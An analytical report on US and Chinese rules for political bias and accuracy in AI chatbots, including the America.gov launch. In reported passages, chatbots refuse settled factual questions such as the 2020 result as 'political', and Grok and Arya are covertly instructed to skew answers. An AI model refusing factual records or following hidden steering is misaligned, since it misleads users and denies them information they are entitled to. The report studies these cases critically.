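Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or conflicting. Under the principle of ideological neutrality, it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

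A vendor can satisfy the ban on encoded judgments by disclosing them. The order tells the budget office to accept a system prompt, specifications, test results or similar documents as proof, and vendors should not normally have to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The ban also depends on intent, so a slant that a model picked up from its training data would not breach it. The truth-seeking requirement has neither exception, so a false answer breaches it even if the vendor disclosed it or did not intend it.

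The order binds agencies, including the military departments and government-owned corporations, and applies to AI companies only through their contracts. It allows exceptions for national security systems. It gives private citizens no right to sue over a slanted answer, and it states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models sold on the private market. A vendor that breaks the contract terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

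The order presents the behavior of three unnamed models as cases of ideology displacing truth. One, apparently Google's Gemini in early 2024, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures, which was plainly inaccurate. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, which was not even-handed. The third told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would find that answer absurd, but it is a moral judgement that no evidence could show to be false.

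### What agencies must ask of vendors

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, 120 days to write guidance for agencies. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the deadline. The guidance tells agencies to require the two principles in every new purchase of a language model. Its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI", so it reads as a ban on dogma of any kind.

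Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides, and a way to report answers that breach the principles. They must also ask for a model card or similar document, which usually summarises the model's training, known risks and test results. An agency that wants more assurance can request the system prompt, a description of what the filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and details of any changes a reseller has made. It can also ask what the developer changed to satisfy any government other than the US federal government, which would include changes made to comply with Chinese censorship rules or US state laws.

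The optional documents matter most for detecting steering. A vendor could supply every compulsory document without revealing an instruction like the one that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism in February 2025. Vought notes that agencies may want the optional documents for models that face the public. The models behind America.gov fit that description.

Agencies should make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. They need to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and should do so before extending them. Models acquired under a free open-source licence are exempt, but agencies should still check them before use. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office renews it.

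Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report offending answers. Two weeks later, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of contracts already in force. The text supports her criticism, since it sets no passing score for bias and does not require agencies to run their own tests. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, complains in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that agencies also cannot inspect training data or retrieval systems. An agency that follows the guidance therefore mostly judges the vendor's paperwork. This could even favour secretive companies, since supplying a full system prompt invites more questions than supplying a thin model card.

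### The trade commission's theory of deception

Executive Order 14365, signed on the same day as the budget office's guidance, was a second order and concerned AI sold to everyone. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to explain how federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The commission responded on 1 July 2026 with a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Both voting commissioners approved the notice (FTC, 2026).

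The commission begins by arguing that AI companies have told consumers in their advertising, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output possible. Its evidence includes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers".

The commission concludes from this that consumers reasonably expect accuracy. According to the law firm Steptoe, it also cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. But in a passage quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the commission grants that users may want a chatbot to balance accuracy against clarity and brevity, or may ask for something untrue because it is entertaining.

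The commission then applies its usual test for deception, which is whether a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. It thinks a company probably deceives consumers if it deliberately steers a model toward an aim that users did not request and would not expect, and does not tell them. Its main example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". The company's reason for steering makes no difference, so giving way to public pressure or obeying a state law would also count. Hallucinations, the errors that models make because of technical limits, do not count, although Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that a company could still be liable for misstating how often they happen.

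A company may pursue another objective if it discloses that objective clearly enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the notice must be more prominent and persistent the more surprising the objective is.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to be final. The commission took comments until 31 July, and a month later the official record still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date. Even a final version would not be binding law. Policy statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, as the law firm BCLP explains in *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), so the commission would still have to bring a case and persuade a court. But an investigation is expensive for the company, and the prospect of one may lead it to change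 a product long before a case reaches court.

The commission also cites almost no real cases to support its theory. BCLP observes that all but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical, and the exception is an ordinary false claim that an AI tool could replace human workers. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls the premise speculative and contrasts it with a study by Meta's Oversight Board that measured how often models decline to criticise repressive governments. The commission could have cited Grok's instruction of February 2025, in which a company that advertised truthfulness secretly steered its chatbot and admitted doing so.

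### Colorado and the power to override states

Colorado is the commission's chief example of a state that pushes companies to alter answers. Its original Artificial Intelligence Act required AI companies to guard against discriminatory results. The commission interprets this as a broad duty to avoid output that might leave one group worse off than another, even when the harm came from a customer's use of it. Zweifel-Keegan replies that the duty would have applied only where AI was a substantial factor in an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or medical treatment.

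The state replaced that act in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. Developers must supply documentation, and people affected by automated decisions must receive notice. A developer can share liability for discrimination if the customer used the product as the developer intended or advertised. The commission still objects, calling it "predictable" that a company worried about liability would put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy and hide the fact.

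Federal law can override a conflicting state law even when Congress has not expressly said so. The commission argues that it would override a state law that required a company to deceive its customers. That argument is sound for such a law, but the commission has not identified one, and Colorado's law does not require anyone to stay silent about how a model works.

The commission's case against Colorado is harder to make because its own remedy is disclosure. Steptoe suggests that a company could obey both governments by telling users prominently that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of what they might otherwise expect. If so, the two laws do not conflict, and the federal law would not override Colorado's. Arnold & Porter thinks the commission might answer that state liability makes hidden distortion more likely and so obstructs the federal law's purpose. That answer would be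 a prediction about how companies behave, and the commission has published no evidence for it.

A separate section of the December order calls for draft legislation that would override conflicting state AI laws. This implies that the commission cannot override them with a policy statement alone.

### Is there a neutral model to return to?

The most basic objection to the statement comes from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), three nonprofits that campaign on free expression and technology. In a joint comment (2026), they argue that the commission assumes an accurate model existed before somebody interfered with it, and that no such model exists.

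The groups base their argument on how developers build a chatbot. The text used in pre-training records only part of how people use language and what they know. In the strict technical sense, a language model is "accurate" if its predictions match that text, including any mistakes in it. Post-training then makes the model usable, which requires somebody to decide which answers are better. The groups quote the researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who warn that even a representative cross-section of the public would probably reproduce the assumptions of their society at that moment when rating answers.

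The groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but they argue that a model's behaviour as a whole can't be called accurate, any more than a search engine's ranking can.

Accuracy is also ambiguous, as Zweifel-Keegan points out. It could mean that a model faithfully reflects its training data, or it could require training data that reflect reality. These standards can conflict. Ceron and colleagues found far more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the training data they examined. A developer who trains away the resulting lean makes the model less faithful to its data, but leaving the lean in place passes on any distortion the data contain. Both options involve judgement, and the commission's preference for unaltered output does not settle which one to choose.

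The constitutional objection builds on the technical one. If making a model consists of decisions about what to include and favour, it resembles editing, which the First Amendment protects from government interference. The groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court in 2024 treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. They also imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. Few Americans would accept it as consumer protection if an agency decided that a paper had promised its readers the truth, found a hidden ideology in its reporting, and made the editors change their coverage or print a warning.

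The best reply is that the commission does not need a neutral baseline, because deception is a gap between what a company tells its customers and what it does. Users of a "truth-seeking" chatbot would want to know that Grok had been instructed to ignore Musk's critics, whatever it would have said about him without that instruction. The three groups concede that deception law may apply when a company secretly designs a product to do something other than what it claims. Arnold & Porter expects the commission to answer the constitutional objection by saying that it is pursuing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, and is leaving editorial judgement alone.

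That reply succeeds for a specific hidden instruction, but it gives much less support to the commission's broader claim that users have been promised the best possible output. "Safe, accurate, and secure" is a different promise from "truth-seeking", and it gives customers who read it some warning that safety will sometimes come first. The commission cites no survey of what consumers expect. Its 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots, which is a good reason to protect them, but not what they think a company has promised. "Best" also has no agreed meaning for a question that evidence cannot settle. A court could establish whether a company concealed an instruction, but it would struggle to decide which answer about abortion was the most accurate.

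A model that is neutral in every respect is probably impossible, but a developer can still build one that correctly names the winner of an election and treats both sides of a dispute similarly, and can tell users whose views it consulted. If a company advertised any of these things, the law could hold it to that claim.

### Disclosure without a ruling on truth

Much of the disagreement goes away if the government asks companies only to disclose information. FDD, which supports the proposed statement, wants AI companies to label answers that rely heavily on media controlled by hostile governments. Applying the label would not require anyone to decide whether the material was true. FDD compares it to existing rules that make advertisers disclose hidden ties behind an endorsement. It also suggests that developers keep records of their main data sources to support the accuracy claims they already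 make.

The three groups opposed to the statement also favour some disclosure. They think a requirement to publish model cards or system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, because the law gives companies less protection against having to reveal "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A system prompt already exists, so publishing it does not force a company to profess a belief. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. They object to the notice the commission has in mind, which would require a company to announce that it puts an ideology ahead of accuracy. A developer that believes it made its choices for fairness or safety would have to describe them in its critics' terms.

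This is the more persuasive version of the government's case. It would catch hidden instructions without giving officials power over answers, and it would apply equally to left-wing and right-wing owners. The drawback is that a company could still openly instruct its chatbot to say false things. Under the commission's own theory, Gab could keep the instruction that the 2020 election "was rigged" if it told Arya's users about it prominently enough.

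Disclosure also has practical limits, because a system prompt reveals nothing about post-training and most users will not read one. FDD itself cites a Pew finding that people click on the sources within an AI search summary only 1% of the time. Disclosure may still work if a few outsiders read the prompt closely, as happened with Grok. FDD's labels would flag Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media but not interference by an American owner.

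### Are the rules themselves a form of steering?

Critics say these rules also steer chatbots, and there is good evidence that this was the intent. The July order's list of objectionable ideas includes critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, but no equivalent ideas from the right. Some of these are subjects of research as well as political causes. An official who has read only the order's opening section could see a model's accurate description of studies of unconscious bias as a violation. Trump's appeal at the signing went well beyond federal purchasing. He said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and urged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

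The rules themselves are more even-handed than the speeches. Both principles would apply to a model with a hidden conservative bias, and Vought's guidance does not mention DEI. A government is also entitled to decide what it buys. Even the three groups that oppose the trade commission's statement say the purchasing order "may well be permissible" as long as it covers only the government's own models.

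On the day of the signing, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent letters to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Markey (2025) called the order "patently unconstitutional" and urged the companies to fight it. His strongest argument is that many of them hold federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars, which gives them a reason to avoid any answer that would upset the administration. Because the standard of neutrality is vague, the safest course is to avoid a wide range of answers. A vendor could limit this effect by giving federal customers a separate system prompt, but it might find one cautious model cheaper to maintain.

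Markey's factual claims are weaker. He dismissed the claim of left-wing bias as baseless, although people from both parties have judged most models to lean left on many questions. As evidence of right-wing bias, he quoted Grok saying that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, but a chatbot's explanation of its own training is poor evidence, even when plausible.

Andrew Bailey, the Republican who was then Missouri's attorney general, complained in *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". Bailey called the ranking a "straightforward historical question". He demanded that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta explain whether they had trained their models to treat political viewpoints differently,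 and that they hand over all internal records on how they select or censor inputs. He cited a state consumer protection law, on the theory that a company deceives customers if it sells biased answers as neutral. The trade commission later adopted the same theory.

Bailey's question has no factual answer. Trump did move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, as Bailey pointed out, but how much that should count in a ranking on antisemitism is a matter of judgement. A chatbot that put Trump first would have been no more accurate. An even-handed chatbot would have set out each president's record and left the ranking to the user.

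Both men tried to influence what companies do with their chatbots, but Bailey applied more pressure. Markey asked companies to resist and attached no penalty. Bailey, who had the power to investigate, demanded confidential records and suggested that the companies might lose a legal protection for platforms that host other people's content. His letters came much closer to using the state's power to get a different answer about a politician.

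The trade commission would have even more power, and would use it under an administration that disputes some settled facts. The three groups note that the White House has accused a former election security official of "falsely and baselessly" denying that the 2020 election was stolen. An answer that Biden won satisfies the truth-seeking principle as written but contradicts the government that enforces it. The groups add that a later commission could use the same authority against answers it disliked about climate change or vaccines.

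Groups with different politics share this worry. The libertarian Cato Institute objects that the commission would be judging subjectively what counts as the best output, and notes that the commission used a very similar argument in February 2026 to warn Apple News about its selection of stories. Free Press (2026), a group that campaigns on media policy, argues that the commission is not equipped to determine whether outputs are true.

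Unequal enforcement would be the clearest sign of steering, and the three groups expect it. They note that the Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million days after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", while in February 2026 Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic, which he described as a "radical left, woke company". The contrast is suggestive, but neither decision shows how an agency would apply the neutrality principle, because the xAI contract came shortly before the July order and Trump's stated grievance was that Anthropic had tried to hold the military to its terms of service. The trade commission's handling of xAI is stronger evidence. The commission quoted xAI's promise of truth in its statement, but the groups say it has not investigated whether xAI kept that promise.

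### One historical question under each rule

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to the public and to a federal agency, and advertises it as accurate. A user asks whether the American colonists declared independence to protect slavery. Some relevant facts are settled. In November 1775 the royal governor of Virginia offered freedom to people enslaved by rebels if they would fight for Britain, which angered many slaveholders. By then colonists had been resisting British taxes for a decade. Historians disagree about how much the fear of losing slavery influenced the decision, but most do not consider it the main cause.

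The chatbot replies that protecting slavery was the main reason and mentions no disagreement. The outcome under each rule depends partly on how the chatbot came to give that answer.

| Rule | A hidden instruction to stress slavery | The same instruction, prominently disclosed | No instruction; the lean came from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| July order, truth-seeking | Breach: the answer conceals real uncertainty | Breach, for the same reason | Breach, for the same reason |
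| July order, ban on encoded judgments | Breach | Probably no breach, since users can see the judgement | No breach, since nobody intended it |
| Budget office guidance | The agency may never find out unless it requests the system prompt | The agency can weigh it before buying | Staff can report the answer; the vendor must correct it or risk the contract |
| Trade commission's proposed statement | Probably deceptive | Probably lawful | Probably outside the theory, as a technical limit |

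Colorado's law would not apply, because the chatbot is not deciding anyone's job, loan or medical care. A better answer would describe the governor's offer and the earlier tax disputes, and explain what historians disagree about. That answer would satisfy every rule in the table, and the company could train a model to give it without deciding who is right.

If the company instead secretly told its chatbot to leave slavery out of the story of independence, every result in the first column would stay the same, because that column follows the wording of the rules. But the trade commission's "historical injustices" example and the July order's list of ideologies describe only the original instruction. A company trying to avoid trouble would have good reason to worry more about its chatbot saying too much about slavery than too little.

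## America.gov, the US government's own chatbot

The US government was already a large customer for AI when President Trump launched its own public chatbot, America.gov, at an event in Washington on 29 September 2026. He also signed an executive order that will connect many federal services to the chatbot. Visitors can type or speak a question, or attach a file, without an account. They might ask how to replace a Social Security card, register to vote or buy a national park pass. The chatbot writes a short answer with links to official pages.

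The National Design Studio, a White House team, built America.gov. Trump created the studio in August 2025 to make federal services easier to use and better looking, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, leads it as chief design officer. The studio's listed projects also include Real Food, the nutrition site that sent visitors to Grok in February 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, runs America.gov.

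Gebbia told CNBC that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok power the chatbot, and Google confirmed its role (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). The site displays neither name prominently.

*White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump's order, number 14432, requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. The White House budget office has 90 days, until 28 December 2026, to tell them how. According to Stan, the requirement applies to online services with more than 100,000 users a year. Tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies are exempt. People will sign in through Login.gov, the government's existing sign-in system. The site must not create "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans.

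### What officials promised

The government made its main promises about accuracy on the site itself. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, quotes the promise that "every answer comes from official government websites with links to the original sources". The site's makers count 29,000 such websites and also promise that "the accuracy of our answers is never influenced by third parties". In a press release, the White House told Americans they could "ask any question" and get an up-to-date answer.

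None of these statements uses the word "objective", and they are weaker than a claim of objectivity. An answer can come entirely from official pages and still be one-sided, because the administration controls those pages. The promise about third parties is odd, because two outside companies trained the models that produce the chatbot's answers. It also doesn't cover the White House, which isn't a third party on its own website and has the greatest interest in what a government chatbot says about the government.

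The phrase "every answer" was also not quite accurate, because anyone who typed "play Minecraft" got a rewritten version of the poem that ends the video game, in which the player became a "constituent". This harmless joke suggests that the developers could attach a prepared reply to particular words.

On launch day, the chatbot had limits on what it would answer, including about politics. According to the site's list of common questions, it did not offer "campaign or party information", and the chatbot turned down some requests for financial, tax and legal advice. Axios tried a question that the site suggested, "How can I invest in my child's future?" The chatbot replied that it could not give investment advice, but then described some options, including Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children.

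### The first afternoon

At first the chatbot answered political questions directly. Katz (2026) reported in *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* that it said Biden had won and cited the National Archives, which keeps the official electoral count. Weissert and two colleagues at the Associated Press (AP) asked about other subjects on which Trump disputes the record. The chatbot told them that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed" the 2020 result, and that recent warming is "largely from human greenhouse-gas emissions". When they asked about a third term for Trump, it quoted the constitutional limit of two elections and noted that he had already won twice.

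Axios got similar replies. The chatbot described the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol and confirmed that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, contrary to a story Trump promoted for years.

The refusals began while Trump was still speaking. When the AP asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It replied the same way when reporters asked whether Trump had ever been impeached or convicted of a felony, though he has been both.

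News outlets' timestamps help date the change. By noon, ABC News had posted an AP story about the contradictions, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). Refusals had started by 12:46 p.m. Eastern time, when Axios published an article by Scribner that mentioned them. Katz, at 3:22 p.m., and the AP's account in Fortune, at 4:34 p.m., also said the chatbot had stopped answering.

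That afternoon the CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale asked the White House about the answers. An unnamed official told him the site would "continue to be updated" to provide more features and "the most accurate information from the federal government", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). The official added that "the President and Administration have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election".

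The official's remark about the election makes little sense except as support for Trump's version over the chatbot's. But the official did not say that the chatbot was wrong about Biden, or that anyone had changed it.

### Mixed answers the next day

On Wednesday 30 September, the chatbot gave different people different answers to the same question. At about 9:15 a.m. Lotz, the Axios reporter, asked who won the 2020 election. "I do not provide political commentary, including election results", the chatbot replied. It gave similar refusals to questions about January 6 and Obama's birthplace. An editor in New Jersey also got no answer about the election, but the chatbot told a colleague in northwest Arkansas that Biden had won.

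Wording also affected the responses, though not consistently. In Jacksonville, Florida, another Axios journalist got one response to the plain question about the winner and a different one after asking what federal sources say. Lotz, however, got a refusal even when asking what official documents say about January 6.

The news agency AFP also got refusals that day. Its report, published in The Straits Times as *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), quotes the chatbot declining to offer "analysis of past elections". Yet the chatbot contradicted Trump about the economy. When AFP asked about his claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under Biden, the chatbot answered "No" and cited the government's consumer price index.

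By the time Axios published Lotz's article, at 4:47 p.m., the chatbot was again answering directly that Biden won, that Obama was born in Hawaii and that people broke into the Capitol. The White House sent Axios a statement much like the one it had given Dale, promising "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources", but did not explain why the chatbot had refused to answer or why it had stopped refusing.

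### What could have caused the changes

A new instruction best explains what happened on Tuesday. During a single event, the chatbot went from answering to refusing, and it used the same phrase to refuse on several subjects. Someone in government also had an obvious reason to change the system prompt or add a filter, because Democratic politicians were quickly sharing the answers. Senator Adam Schiff of California posted a screenshot about Biden's victory with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration."

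That evidence is circumstantial. Fortune's headline on the AP report said that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, but AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. AFP was right to be cautious, because no official has confirmed a change and nobody has produced an instruction telling the chatbot to stop answering.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel agency, gave Axios some more innocent explanations. One is that the chatbot was applying a vague rule against politics at random, as models can with borderline questions. That would explain why people in different places got opposite replies on Wednesday, and why the question about inflation, which is further from any campaign, still got an answer. It fits Tuesday less well, because if the same rule had applied all along, some of the earliest questions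 should have been refused, but the reports describe answers first and refusals afterwards. Still, a handful of reporters asked only a few questions each, which is too small a sample to rule out chance.

Nesting also suggested that Gemini and Grok might handle the same question differently. Google blocked election questions in its own consumer Gemini chatbot in 2024, so perhaps Gemini refused while Grok named the winner. But a customer that buys the model doesn't necessarily get that block. The explanation also requires that something changed during the launch, such as the share of questions sent to each model.

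Stored answers may have added to the confusion. America.gov's operators tell users that the site may reuse some answers for up to two hours, so two people asking at the same moment could see replies written under different instructions. But storage can only prolong the use of an existing reply, so something else must have produced both the answers and the refusals.

If the stated two-hour limit is right, any answer stored before the refusals began on Tuesday would have expired by 2:46 p.m. that day, so the correct answers on Wednesday were not leftovers. One of the models must have written a new answer naming Biden no more than two hours before the user in Arkansas saw it, which means that whatever changed on Tuesday was not a complete and lasting block on the election question.

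The most likely explanation therefore combines several causes. Someone probably tightened an instruction or filter during the launch, and the models applied it unevenly. Someone may have loosened it again on Wednesday afternoon, or Lotz may have been luckier with the later attempts.

Even proof that the chatbot had been given a new instruction would not show why. An official may have wanted to spare Trump embarrassment, or a product team may have wanted to keep a site about passports and benefits out of a political fight. Rumman Chowdhury, founding director of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that the pattern could be a matter of probability, and that the limits could also be making the answers "ideologically aligned with what the president or his party wants".

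### Evidence that would settle it

The operators could settle most of these questions from their records. Outsiders could have learned a good deal by sending the chatbot the same prompts many times, in new sessions, throughout both days.

| Explanation | What the operators' records would show | What repeated outside tests would show |
|---|---|---|
| A new instruction or filter | A dated edit on 29 September | A sudden shift for most users, on all the affected subjects |
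| A borderline rule applied at random | The same rule before and after | A steady mix of answers and refusals, even for one user |
| Two models behaving differently | Refusals mostly from one model | Refusals linked to one of two recognisable writing styles |
| Stored answers | A reused copy behind some replies | Identical wording that disappears within two hours |

When Axios published, the government had not released any of those records. The GSA had not responded to questions about the chatbot's limits, and the chatbot declined to reveal its instructions. Nobody outside the government knew which model had written which answer. xAI's record has gaps, but it does publish prompts for Grok. Reporters can request the GSA chatbot's instructions and their edit history under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not cover private companies.

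### Accuracy, even-handedness and independence

When America.gov has answered questions, it has mostly been accurate. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group quoted by AFP, found that the early answers were generally based on evidence and backed by government records, even where those records contradicted the administration. None of the answers these outlets published said that Trump won in 2020.

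But this accuracy depends on the official pages. The chatbot attributed its answer on global warming to "federal climate-science pages". Trump has called climate change a hoax, and he ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to review its formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. If agencies rewrote or deleted their climate pages, the chatbot's answer could change without anyone changing its instructions. The links beneath the answer would still lead to an official source, so a user who checked them would find nothing wrong.

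There is much less evidence about even-handedness, because reporters mostly asked questions with factual answers, which can't show how the chatbot treats competing views on, say, how many immigrants the country should admit. The reported refusals mostly concerned Trump. They might still be even-handed if the chatbot also refused to say whether the House impeached Bill Clinton or who won the 2024 election, but none of these reports mentions such a test. The answer about inflation is slight evidence in the chatbot's favour, since a filter meant to block every contradiction of Trump should have blocked it.

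Relying on official pages also makes it harder for a chatbot to treat disputed policies fairly. If a user asks whether a tariff is working, government websites will supply the administration's case for it and probably little from its critics. This did less harm on the first day than one might expect. The Digital Democracy Institute noted that the chatbot used official documents to contradict some of the administration's framing of immigration.

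America.gov is not independent, whatever caused the refusals. The president's staff built it, a federal agency under him runs it, and the questions that drew the most attention were about him. To the builders' credit, the first answers suggest that nobody had scripted a false account of 2020. But the owner can withdraw a correct answer without telling anyone, and users could not tell whether that had happened or the answer had changed by chance.

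### Should a service portal answer political questions?

There is a reasonable case for declining to answer. People come to America.gov for help with a form or a benefit, and a clerk at a passport counter would not normally discuss elections with them. The chatbot's answers also appear to carry the government's authority, so a careless sentence about a politician could do more harm than one from a commercial chatbot. Schiff's post shows how quickly an answer can be used in a political attack. The operators could argue that a site serving people of every party should avoid such disputes, just as it avoids giving investment advice.

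This argument works for opinions and campaign material. It would justify refusing to say which party has the better health policy or whether Trump was a better president than Biden.

It does not work for the result of an election. The National Archives publishes the electoral count on an official website, the kind of source the chatbot is supposed to use. Someone who asks who won in 2020 is asking for a federal record, and the site's rule against "campaign or party information" does not cover that. Refusing to answer also does harm that silence on other subjects does not, because by classing election results as "political commentary", the chatbot presented a settled fact as a matter of opinion, which is close to what Trump's supporters have argued about 2020 for years.

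Congress keeps the records of impeachments, so those are federal too. Trump's felony conviction came from a New York state court, so the operators of a federal information portal have a better excuse for leaving it out. But they could still have the chatbot say that the record belongs to a state court instead of calling the question political.

The chatbot's first answer about 2020 was a good example because it named the winner, cited the Archives and offered no opinion. A published rule could require the chatbot to treat every official record the same way, whichever party the record embarrasses, and to decline requests for opinions. Outsiders could then identify a refusal to report an official record as a fault.

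### The expansion planned for 2027

In October and November, discussion of the site turned to whether it could deliver services. In *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*, Robles (2026) reported that former officials wanted to go beyond a single portal and change the underlying systems that determine eligibility for federal and state benefits and enrol people in them. In FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026), other government technology specialists said the true test would be whether the site made services easier to reach, and that it did not yet do so.

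For now, the site mainly sends people elsewhere. Its makers promise that by early 2027 users will be able to "complete forms, applications, renewals all in one place", including enrolment in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Passports will come first. Mary Bati, the National Design Studio's chief information officer, said in an interview reported by FedScoop that online passport applications would start to appear in December 2026. She expects the "vast majority of Americans" to be able to apply online by the end of 2027.

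These services will require people to identify themselves. The budget office prepared for this a month before the launch, when Vought (2026), in *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, told agencies to use Login.gov as the standard sign-in for their online services. Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) contrasts this with the launch speeches, which stressed that nobody needed to sign in. Both descriptions are correct for now, since asking a question is anonymous and applying for something will not be. The order's ban on a central system of records should limit what the site can compile about each person, but how much will depend on the guidance the budget office must give agencies by 28 December.

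Bati stressed that the studio and the GSA "don't own" the services behind the site. The State Department will still decide who gets a passport, and America.gov will be a "doorway". But the operators will control what applicants read before they reach the department, including what the chatbot tells them about whether they qualify. Bati also said the chatbot is constantly changing. A person who gets one answer about a Medicare deadline in the morning and another in the afternoon could miss the deadline and go without cover. That is more serious than an unexplained refusal to answer a question about the 2020 election, which is an annoyance to someone who can look up the result elsewhere.

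## China's rules for chatbots and the answers they produce

China's rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony, so the government's intention is public. By contrast, no official has explained why America.gov stopped answering questions about the 2020 election. The Chinese rules do not set out a reply to each question, however. Companies shape the replies through their training data, post-training and filters, so an outsider often still has to guess where a particular refusal came from.

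### From a list of values to a pass mark

China's controls on chatbots grew out of older rules for the internet. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file those algorithms with the authorities and assess their safety, according to the lawyers' overview *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Similar duties for synthetic text, voices and images followed in January 2023.

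The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Seven agencies issued them, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Their stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security and the public interest (Han Kun, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*, 2023).

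Pan and Xu set out the main duties in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 contains the requirement about socialist values and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism, undermines social stability or harms "the nation's image". Under Article 17, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it releases a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's existing laws on cybersecurity and data.

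The register of approved services held 611 services and 306 apps in November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. By 31 October 2026 it had grown to 1,245 services and 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Developers who build an app on someone else's registered model register the app with a local office, and the app must display the model's name and number.

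A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, specifies how many forbidden answers are too many, which the measures do not. It took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is an English translation. The standard is recommended ("GB/T"), not compulsory, but officials designed it to support registration, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to meet it. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

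The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist values, and range from inciting subversion and "harming the national image" to pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest concern matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable medical advice. Much of the standard would therefore be familiar to safety teams in any country.

Companies must prepare three sets of test questions and update them at least monthly. The first set has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. Assessors sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of these risks. The second set has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. The third has at least 500 questions the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

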